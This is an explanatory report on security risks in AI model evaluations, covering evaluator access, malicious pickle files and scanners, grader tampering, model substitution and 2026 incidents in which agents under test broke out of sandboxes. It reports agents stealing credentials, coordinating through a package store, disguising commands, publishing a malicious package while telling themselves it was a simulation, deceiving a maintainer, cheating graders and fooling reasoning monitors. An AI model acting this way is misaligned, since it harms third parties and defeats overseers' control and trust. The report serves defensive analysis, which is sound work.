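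Deeper access is harder to combine with a cap on exported data. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the full set of logits for one token takes up 200 KB at two bytes each, while the token itself takes up about 4 bytes. A daily allowance of 10 GB would cover the logits for only 50,000 tokens, or roughly 50 replies of average length. Activations can also be large. Evaluators who need this data could instead run their analysis on the developer's machines and take away only the results, which might be a few pages of numbers. For evaluators who need access to the weights, Hurel and colleagues suggest secure enclaves and environments that block all exports.

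Limits on outgoing data can't stop someone from carrying data out of the building on a portable drive, which can easily hold 1 TB. They do even less to protect know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier study's approach to the methods that developers use to improve their models, and identifies 44 possible attacks. Some of the developers' methods are simple enough to pass on in a short conversation or pick up by looking at a screen. This is a bigger concern with evaluators who work in a developer's offices than with those who only query a model from outside.

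### How evaluators' access differs from customers'

For a released model, an evaluator's key gives a distiller little that fake customer accounts don't already provide. A key to a model that the public can't use is more valuable, because it could be one of the few ways for a distiller to query that model. By September 2026, Anthropic had not seen any attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the general public. If the developer is about to release the model, the advantage is brief, because distillers can wait for the release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

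The most worrying effect of evaluators' present access is that it makes distillation easier, mainly because it includes raw reasoning. Log-probabilities and logits also make it easier to recover a model's width and last layer, but leaking these would do much less damage. Evaluators' access doesn't make the weights easier to copy as long as they stay on machines that evaluators can't read. An evaluator who can read the weights directly could copy them much more easily than any customer could.

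No public case appears to show anyone using an evaluator's access to extract a closed model in any of these ways. Carlini and colleagues used features available to ordinary customers. The LLaMA leak involved outside researchers, but Meta had sent them the weights. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think developers can probably manage the risk.

The closest warning sign is Anthropic's February disclosure, which lists security research programmes, along with educational accounts and start-ups, among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Those people may only have pretended to be researchers, so developers should check who applicants are before giving them special access.

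The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because developers can spot millions of suspicious requests on their own servers but can't directly see someone copying transcripts from an evaluator's laptop. Hurel and colleagues recommend that contracts forbid evaluators from recording data in a way that would suit distillation. Such a rule would be hard to apply to raw reasoning, because evaluators need it as evidence for their findings. A developer could keep the transcripts on its own servers and let the evaluator read them there, but the evaluator would then have to trust the developer not to change them.

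## Tampering with models, test code and results

An attacker who gains access to an evaluation might change the model, test code or results instead of copying them. Tampering with the model could harm everyone who uses it. Tampering with the test code or results does not change the model, but could lead a developer to release a model that is more dangerous than it appears.

### Model files that run code

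Some model files can run code as they load. This is a risk for evaluators who download open models, for instance as a comparison or to grade another model's answers. Testing a closed model through an API avoids this risk because the evaluator never opens the file containing the model's weights.

The usual cause is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include importing a function and calling it. This is normally used to rebuild the parts of a model, but an attacker can use it to steal passwords before anyone has asked the model a question. The code has the same permissions as the person who opened the file, so on an evaluator's machine it could do as much damage as a malicious package.

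Weights-only formats avoid this problem. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that a file in Hugging Face's Safetensors format has a short header followed by raw numbers, with nothing to execute. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside review found no critical flaw that would let such a file run code, and that the developers fixed several smaller flaws. The format does not protect the model itself from tampering, because someone who has altered a model's weights can save them as a valid Safetensors file.

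Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure excludes older repositories, so it suggests that new projects are abandoning pickle but doesn't show that older ones have removed it. A model with Safetensors weights can also come with a pickle file. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-R1 and other models that stored training settings in one.

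Attackers already use model files to steal credentials, and one study that Kellas and colleagues cite found that the rate of malicious uploads to Hugging Face rose fivefold in a year. Malicious code can also be outside the weights file. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of an OpenAI model with a loading script that installed password-stealing software. A safe weights format would not have protected anyone who ran the script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed the copy, although HiddenLayer thought somebody had probably inflated the number.

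### What model scanners miss

Most scanners for pickle files compare the functions a file would import with a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. A list of dangerous functions is never complete, and a short list of safe ones blocks many harmless models. A restricted loader, such as PyTorch's weights-only mode, checks a file against a list of safe functions while loading it and stops if the file would import any other function.

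Kellas and colleagues tested four tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. Qin and colleagues tested four on 92 malicious and 959 harmless files, many of them from the earlier study, so the two results for ModelScan are not independent:

| Tool | Malicious files missed (Kellas) | Harmless files rejected (Kellas) | Malicious files missed (Qin) | Harmless files rejected (Qin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
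| ModelScan | 10.7% | 6.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| ModelTracer | 47.6% | 0% | – | – |
| PickleScan | – | – | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | – | – | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | – | – | 0% | 0.7% |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 0% | 37.7% | – | – |
| PickleBall (a restricted loader) | 0% | 20.2% | – | – |

The rates from Qin and colleagues cover only the files that each tool managed to scan. ModelScan failed to scan about a fifth of all the files. Its 8.4% miss rate represents 7 misses among 83 malicious files, so it must have failed to scan the other 9 of the 92. A team that treated unscanned files as safe would have let in 16 malicious files. PickleScan missed none of the malicious files it scanned, but it failed to scan at least seven others, which were packaged in ways that PyTorch and similar software can open but the older scanners can't.

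False alarms are a security problem too, because people who see a warning on three harmless files in ten may stop reading the warnings. DITTO reduces them by working out what actions a file would take, without carrying them out, and asking a language model whether they look like normal loading. Its results depend on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 malicious files, though these were demonstrations that did no real damage. Qin and colleagues built both the tool and the test set, so DITTO may do worse on attacks they didn't think of.

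PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has had to be fixed repeatedly. The software company GitLab lists one serious flaw that the maintainers fixed in version 0.0.27. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three more that could let malicious files through, one of which GitLab lists as fixed in version 0.0.31. JFrog also makes a model scanner, so it benefits from finding faults in a free one. But PickleScan's blocklist of dangerous modules was still incomplete in March 2026, when GitLab's *PickleScan has multiple stdlib modules with direct RCE not in blocklist* (2026) warned that the latest version, 1.0.3, could pass files that ran an attacker's commands.

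Restricted loaders did better in these tests, but they may not be completely safe either. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) reported in July that they had got past ten scanners and PyTorch's weights-only loader. Three months later, Qin and colleagues wrote that nobody had found a way to misuse the functions on that loader's safe list, so it would help if other researchers checked the *ShadowPickle* result.

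The loader also protects only people who use it. PyTorch now turns it on by default, but it can't open some harmless models, and the makers of some software libraries have turned it off so that their models still load. Kellas and colleagues give the example of flair, a library for analysing text. An evaluator could therefore lose the protection without choosing to. Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by choosing Safetensors files where they exist and opening everything else on a machine that holds no keys.

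### Hugging Face's conversion service

Hugging Face encourages people to move to Safetensors and runs a free service that converts old files. A user names a repository, which they don't have to own, and the service loads the pickle file, saves the weights in the new format and proposes the change to the repository's owner through an official account.

In 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* reported that a malicious model could take over Hugging Face's service for converting models to a safer file format. The service opened pickle files without restrictions, so code in a file could run on the service's machine. That machine had access to the official account's token, which an attacker could have used to propose changes to any public repository on the site under Hugging Face's name. An attacker could also have stayed in the service and altered other people's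 models as it converted them.

Repository owners still had to accept each proposal, but many did so because they trusted the account. It had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. An owner could not have spotted an altered model by reading the proposal, since weights are millions or billions of numbers. Comparing digests would not have helped, because converting a file changes its digest even if every weight stays the same. The owner would have had to load both files safely and compare the numbers.

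HiddenLayer showed that it could run code on the live service, but it did not take the token or alter anyone's model. It found no evidence of a real attack, though it could not rule out an earlier one. Hugging Face could have known about the weakness a year earlier, when the review that cleared the Safetensors format, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), also warned that the conversion program could run malicious code.

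HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, but Hugging Face does not appear to have published an account of the fix. The service's current public code loads files in PyTorch's weights-only mode and checks that the converted weights match the originals. The weights-only mode matters more, because an attacker who controlled the program could skip the check. But the same program still seems to open the untrusted file and submit the proposal, so it needs the token while it runs. As with LiteLLM's scanner and publishing keys, using separate machines for the two steps would protect the token.

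### Read access and write access

An evaluator with read access to a model's weights could copy them but could not change how the model behaves for anyone else. Write access, most commonly in the form of fine-tuning, allows changes. The matrix by Hurel and colleagues therefore gives manipulation a high rating under write access and no rating under read access.

Fine-tuning through an API doesn't normally change the model that the public uses. If the original weights are w, training finds a set of changes, Δ, and produces a separate version with weights

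w′ = w + Δ.

The evaluator queries its own copy of the model, w′, while customers continue to use the original, w. The evaluator can therefore remove every safeguard from w′ without making the public model less safe. The altered copy is still dangerous if a thief can query it, but that risk comes from access to the model rather than tampering with it.

Hurel and colleagues give WormGPT as an example of manipulation. It is a tool for criminals whose creator said he had fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on data about malware. This produced a harmful new model but did not affect people who used the original GPT-J.

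Changes to an evaluator's copy of a model would reach the public only if they ended up in a model the developer releases. An employee of the developer could release the altered copy by mistake, or the evaluator's account could have permission to overwrite files that the public service also uses. The developer might also train its next model on the altered copy's answers. Developers can prevent mistaken releases and overwriting by storing evaluators' copies separately and letting evaluators' accounts write only to those copies. They can also label the answers from these copies and keep them out of training data.

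Comparing the digest of the deployed weights before and after the evaluation is an easier way to find out whether someone has altered the public model than testing it. Testing works poorly because a model with a hidden trigger can behave normally until it receives the trigger. If the digests match, the weights are the same, but someone could still have changed the system prompt, the safety filters or the software that runs the model. Hurel and colleagues mention changes to that software under access to computing infrastructure, which few evaluators need.

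Their paper recommends controls for every category of risk in the matrix except manipulation. The closest is a recommendation to isolate fine-tuning, which they list as a defence against jailbreaks. The omission is strange because they rate write access as the most dangerous type. There appears to be no public case of an evaluator, or a thief with an evaluator's account, altering a model in public use.

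### Altered graders and leaked answers

A test result depends on the grader, the part of the test code that marks each answer. The grader may be a short program or another language model. The evaluator's staff can change it without access to the developer's systems, and so can anyone who supplies or takes over a package that runs on the same machine. If someone changed it to count some harmful answers as refusals, the model would look safer than it is.

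Small changes would be hard to notice. Suppose a model completes 60 of 200 dangerous tasks, or 30%. The standard error of that score is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200),

or about 3.2 percentage points. Changing six marks would lower the score to 27%, which is well within the normal variation between one set of tasks and another. It could still matter if the developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored 30%.

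Evaluators can check whether a grader has been tampered with by keeping the model's original answers and marking them again with a clean copy of the grader on another machine. They can also mix in answers whose correct marks they already know. If a grader wrongly marks 5% of answers at random, 60 of these known answers would give a 95% chance of catching at least one error. They should look like all the others, because malicious code could be written to recognise them and mark them correctly. Language models used as graders also make mistakes without any tampering, so an evaluator needs to know the grader's usual error rate first.

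Many graders are easy to fool, so a false result doesn't require anyone to alter them. In May 2026, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* reported an automated audit of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. All ten had serious weaknesses that could let an agent pass without doing the work. Most of the problem came from the benchmarks' overall design rather than mistakes in particular tasks, so a single flaw could affect almost every score. The audit measured how many tasks an agent could cheat on, not how often agents actually cheat.

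*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (September 2026) argues that benchmarks need continual repair. A later model may easily exploit a weakness that no model could exploit when researchers wrote the benchmark. Repairs can also be too narrow. Deleting a file where an agent found the answers stops the cheating that researchers saw, but the agent may be able to get the same information elsewhere. The paper therefore recommends examining how agents behave after a repair, as well as whether their scores fall. Grading only the final outcome doesn't show whether an agent reached it honestly.

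Leaked answers can inflate a score even if the grader works perfectly. If a model would normally pass a share p of the tasks, and always passes the share ℓ whose answers it has seen, its expected score is

p + ℓ(1 − p).

If a fifth of a test's answers had leaked, a model with a true score of 40% would get 52%. Anyone with the answers could leak them, including the evaluator, a hosting service or somebody who breaks into such a service. OpenAI's models did this when they took benchmark answers from Hugging Face. A leak from a test of dangerous abilities would make a model look more dangerous than it is. If a developer had seen the questions in a test of safe behaviour, it could train its model to pass them without making it safer in general. An evaluator can check for a leak by writing new tasks of similar difficulty and seeing whether the model does much worse on them.

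### Changes to the results

Someone with access to the evaluator's database could also edit the scores after the test, and the evaluator or the developer could leave inconvenient findings out of the published report. The evaluator and the developer can compare logs if both keep them, but under zero-data retention only the evaluator has a copy.

In that case, the evaluator could send the developer a digest of the complete logs when the test ended. The digest would reveal nothing about the questions, and if a dispute arose later, an independent person could use it to check whether the logs had changed. It can't show that the evaluator ran the test properly. It also doesn't prevent selective reporting, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on which results to publish.

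### Whether the tested model is the deployed model

An evaluator who uses an API knows the name of the model but can't see which model is running, so the company running the API could send the requests to another one. Researchers have studied this mainly for open models, where a hosting company might save money by using a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores each weight less precisely. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that such substitutions can invalidate benchmark results, and that a dishonest company could recognise test questions and use the correct model only for them.

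If the weights are public, an auditor can run the real model and compare its answers with the API's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer from the API and several from the real model for each prompt, then ranks the API's answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. If the API's answers rank near the top or bottom too often, the API is probably running a different model.

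Partial substitution is harder to detect. Suppose that replacing the model completely would shift the average score on such a test by δ. Replacing it for only a share ρ of requests shifts the average by ρδ. The random error in an average of N answers shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the number of prompts needed grows roughly in proportion to

1/ρ².

If 50 prompts are enough to detect a complete substitution, detecting a substitution in one request out of ten would take about 5,000. *API-TAIL* (2026) focuses on partial substitution and looks for answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give, instead of relying on averages.

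An honest company can also fail these tests if it uses a different temperature, which controls how random the answers are, or adds its own system prompt. *API-TAIL* warns that an auditor who compares an API with just one version of the real model could mistake such choices for fraud. The auditor has to allow for every reasonable setting, which makes small substitutions easier to hide.

None of this works directly for a closed model, because the auditor has no copy of the weights to compare with. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors often see only what an ordinary user sees, and that checks based on answer style are easy to defeat. It proposes checking summaries of the model's reasoning instead, but the developer controls those too.

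A developer that wanted to mislead an evaluator would not need to recognise the test questions, because the evaluator's key identifies every request. None of these papers documents a developer doing this to a safety evaluator. It is more likely that the tested model differs from the released one without any intent to mislead. Hurel and colleagues say that tests before release typically use development checkpoints, and the developer may train the model further or change its safeguards before releasing it. Even a careful test of the checkpoint could then lead to wrong conclusions about the released model.

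After release, an evaluator could repeat some of its tests from ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't link to the evaluator. A large difference in the results would justify questions to the developer, though new filters or settings might explain it. Small differences would be hard to interpret, and the evaluator could not use customer accounts to repeat tests that need a model without safeguards. For those tests, it would need evidence from the developer that connects the tested weights to the deployed ones, such as matching digests in a signed record.

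## Models under test that acted outside the test environment

A model under test is already inside the evaluation pipeline, so it doesn't have to break in as a thief looking for the evaluator's keys would. When it works as an agent, it can run commands on the test machine, read the files there and try any password it finds. In 2026, during tests of their hacking skills, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real organisations' systems.

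Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a mock system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The agent is told to attack, and developers usually switch off the classifiers that would block hacking in a customer's model. It also has plenty of time. The Claude runs that went wrong lasted 10 to 34 hours. Evaluators repeat these tests so often that even rare behaviour is likely to appear. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* mentions at least thousands of simulations for a typical release.

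The agents reached the internet in different ways. OpenAI's agents exploited software flaws to get out of a closed environment, Irregular left a connection open by mistake, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed access on purpose.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet. They installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI hosted on its own machines, and many of them shared one credential for it.

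According to OpenAI, the agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to reach the internet from 8 July. Some of them guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. They found login credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed, including 14 in one public dataset, and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for the site. They also obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

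One agent launched part of the attack from a benchmark application that someone else had left open on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal's chief technology officer said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the customer's settings let anyone on the internet run code there, and that Modal's platform was unaffected.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used Artifactory as a message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, so an agent that found a credential could share it with hundreds of others. About 700 agents joined the attack.

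OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers online. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked. They had already found a way to generate the flags, but they expected the grader to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

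Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents overloaded Artifactory, and the staff who investigated found signs that someone had gained administrator rights. OpenAI blocked that route, stopped giving new runs the shared credential and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents escaped the test environment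 through a different flaw the next day.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI investigated its agents and found Hugging Face credentials among their files. On 20 July, 12 days after the agents first reached the internet, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in.

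The agents also tampered with OpenAI's test systems. One agent replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory with its own version, which could have given it control of the machine it was supposed to hack. OpenAI found no sign that any test had used the altered image. METR found that agents had disguised some commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both findings could be true, because an unaltered log can still record a disguised command.

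### Irregular's open connection

Irregular's tests of Claude were also supposed to have no internet access. According to Anthropic, a misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open, while the prompt told Claude it had no internet access. Neither company checked the connections carefully enough before the tests or watched the logs closely enough during them.

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Six of them had led to break-ins at three organisations. The review missed a group of transcripts in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and this turned up no other incident as serious.

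The most harmful incident involved Claude Opus 4.7, whose task was to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real domain. In four runs, it attacked the real company instead, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. It also deleted records. In another exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

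Other developers' models made the same mistake about the company name. OpenAI says that one of its models broke into a real website and used credentials it had found to operate the site. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems and that a Meta model hacked an outside service. The public learned of these cases over seven weeks:

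| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | Earliest of the other Claude incidents |
| May | Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic reviews its transcripts and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
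| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 7 August | Semafor reports on Meta's case alongside the others |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| 18 September | Bloomberg reports Google's case |

Constantin says Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July, but Anthropic says it found the problem and told Irregular. Irregular says that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. A single underlying issue is plausible, since the same open connection could explain every case. But Anthropic says its first three incidents happened in three different scenarios, and only one of them involved the company name.

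### How a package scanner lost its credentials

Claude Mythos 5 got into a security company's systems through the company's malware scanner. Its task was to break into a fictional company, and about 30 actions into the run it used credentials from the exercise to reach the real internet. It also found instructions for the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, expecting the fictional company to install it.

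Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account to publish the package, and the account required an email address. It took over 1,000 actions trying to get one. It looked for a phone number to register with, then for money to pay for the number, and finally found a free email service that worked. It published the package about 1,400 actions into the run.

Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. When real scanners began installing the package, it described them as part of the exercise.

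PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to look for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials while installing the package. The malicious code sent them to a collection point Mythos 5 had set up, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

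The security company failed to keep credentials out of its scanner's reach. A malware scanner is likely to run malicious code, so it should not be able to reach anything that opens a live database. Anthropic mentions no stolen credentials from the other 14 systems, which suggests that their isolation worked. LiteLLM lost its publishing keys because of a similar weakness, although in that case the scanner itself was malicious.

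PyPI's checks limited the damage but did not reveal that an AI model under test had uploaded the package. Anthropic discovered this on 24 July. By the time it published its findings, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed a break-in.

### Tests with deliberate internet access

AISI tested seven models as agents on simulated networks in 122 runs, and gave them internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It did not set detailed limits on what they could reach online or tell them how they could use the connection. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The agents did not break into AISI's own systems.

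In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

Agents also sent harmful files to real people and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow. One posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents used the accounts it left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had publicly exposed. AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real harm.

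AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says these cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

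In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide and left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

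Agents can also act outside the test environment in tests that are not about hacking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes three such events from October 2026 in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Agents probed its website and impersonated staff, but did not reach any private data. The events occurred during an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. It was an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists similar behaviour by MiniMax, GLM and Grok models, which tried to get past a website's registration and bot checks during public benchmark runs, apparently without success.

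In some other cases, it is unclear whether anyone was testing the agents. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traced suspicious activity back to at least 6 March and linked some of it to OpenAI's agents. It described three attempts to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described two more attempts, both of which failed. It found no access to non-public information in that data.

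### Why detection took so long

AISI found its incident much faster than Anthropic and Irregular found theirs:

| Test | Internet access | Who noticed | Time before they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated networks | Allowed | AISI's security team | Three days |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Blocked, but agents broke out | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 12 days for OpenAI |
| Irregular's tests of Gemini | Open by mistake | Irregular told the developers | Two to three months |
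| Irregular's tests of Claude, first three incidents | Open by mistake | Anthropic | Up to almost four months |
| Irregular's test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Open by mistake | Anthropic | About seven months |

AISI was monitoring its network traffic, while Anthropic mostly relied on automated reviews of a sample of transcripts from outside evaluations after the tests had ended. But AISI's system was general, and it raised the alarm because an agent used Tor. An agent that stayed on ordinary websites might have gone unnoticed for longer.

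Irregular says that ordinary security tools don't work well for these tests because they flag the attacks that agents are supposed to carry out. The real incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of normal runs, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real incident. Incidents should be much easier to detect in a test that is meant to have no internet access, since any traffic to an outside address would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

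Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its first three incidents and found that they would have missed Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation convinced them too. Systems that check and block actions as they happen reliably caught it.

A researcher at the security company SentinelOne said there could be victims no one knows about (Claims Journal, *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks*, 2026). METR (2026) ran an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

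### Supplier failures and model failures

Developers and evaluators disagree about how much these incidents reveal about the models. Constantin argues that one badly configured test environment is a supplier management problem, whereas four developers separately losing control of their models would be an AI capability problem. Irregular says the real company's website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it, and that the case therefore shows little about any particular model. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), called blocking internet access a matter of "basic control measures".

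Anthropic at first took a similar view, writing in July that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since Claude had been told that everything was simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. It now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way and were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

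Its best evidence comes from experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of output from the package-scanner run, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also added signs that the internet was real and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. This raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before.

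Telling Mythos 5 unambiguously that the target was real did stop it from publishing the package by the original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The reruns are imperfect evidence, because they began partway through a run in which the model had already left the test environment, and other AI models graded the results. But they make it hard to argue that Mythos 5 attacked real systems only because its instructions were misleading.

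The evidence against the other Claude models is weaker. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It continued much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. SecurityWeek reports that in the January incident, the older model treated its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%. A clearer prompt might have prevented both incidents.

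AISI's results are also hard to explain as a supplier failure, because AISI had opened the connection deliberately and the agents deceived people without being told to. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The comparison is not entirely fair, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left online. AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, so that agents thought the task was impossible within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

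Supplier failure and the models' behavior each partly explain the incidents in Irregular's tests. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environment had been closed. Several developers' models attacked the same real company, but that doesn't rule out a problem with the models, which could share a tendency to ignore evidence that a target is real. Supplier failure doesn't explain the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI ran that test on its own systems and its agents had to defeat the isolation before they could reach anyone else.

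METR's review of the Hugging Face attack is the only published outside investigation of these incidents, and it focuses on the agents' behaviour rather than OpenAI's security. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in API credits for its experiments. It had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and it described them as often unreliable. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators influenced how it drafted and edited the review.

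Anthropic has signed an initial eight-week agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents. The agreement lets METR speak to staff and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published the results yet. AISI is also arranging a METR review.

### Exposed weights and new safeguards

None of these accounts reports that a model's weights were exposed. Anthropic says its tests ran on separate machines without access to its sensitive systems, and Irregular found no evidence of a breach of its customers' systems. The risk to weights was most worrying in OpenAI's case, because agents gained administrator rights over part of its research infrastructure and access to tokens for the service that manages its secrets. By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the internal research model family involved.

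The agents took or reused many credentials, including exposed Hugging Face logins, a GitHub token that another agent had left online and the scanner's keys. Leaked credentials are a greater risk when hundreds of agents can search for them at once, share what they find and try it immediately. A model under test may therefore find and use a key that an evaluator leaves on the test machine.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. They should keep API keys outside the test environment and, by default, allow no connection except to the model itself. Before each evaluation, they should check those settings, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the tasks can be solved. During a run, a monitor should stop any agent that goes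 beyond its permitted targets.

Anthropic also wants prompts to tell the model what it must not do, instead of claiming that it has no internet access. This should help, but not reliably. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its permitted targets just before a harmful action, it stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when they gave the reminder three turns earlier. Technical barriers are safer because they do not depend on the model following an instruction throughout a run of many hours.

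Irregular has cut off all internet access until it has a new way to contain the models, according to Semafor. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that some models will still need controlled access, because a test has to resemble a real attack to show what a model can do. One compromise is to give agents saved copies of websites and packages, but OpenAI's agents escaped through a service meant to provide packages safely. AISI is building detailed network controls and live monitoring into its tests, and will require staff to justify internet access each time. OpenAI is reviewing its rules for outside testers, including how they should report incidents.

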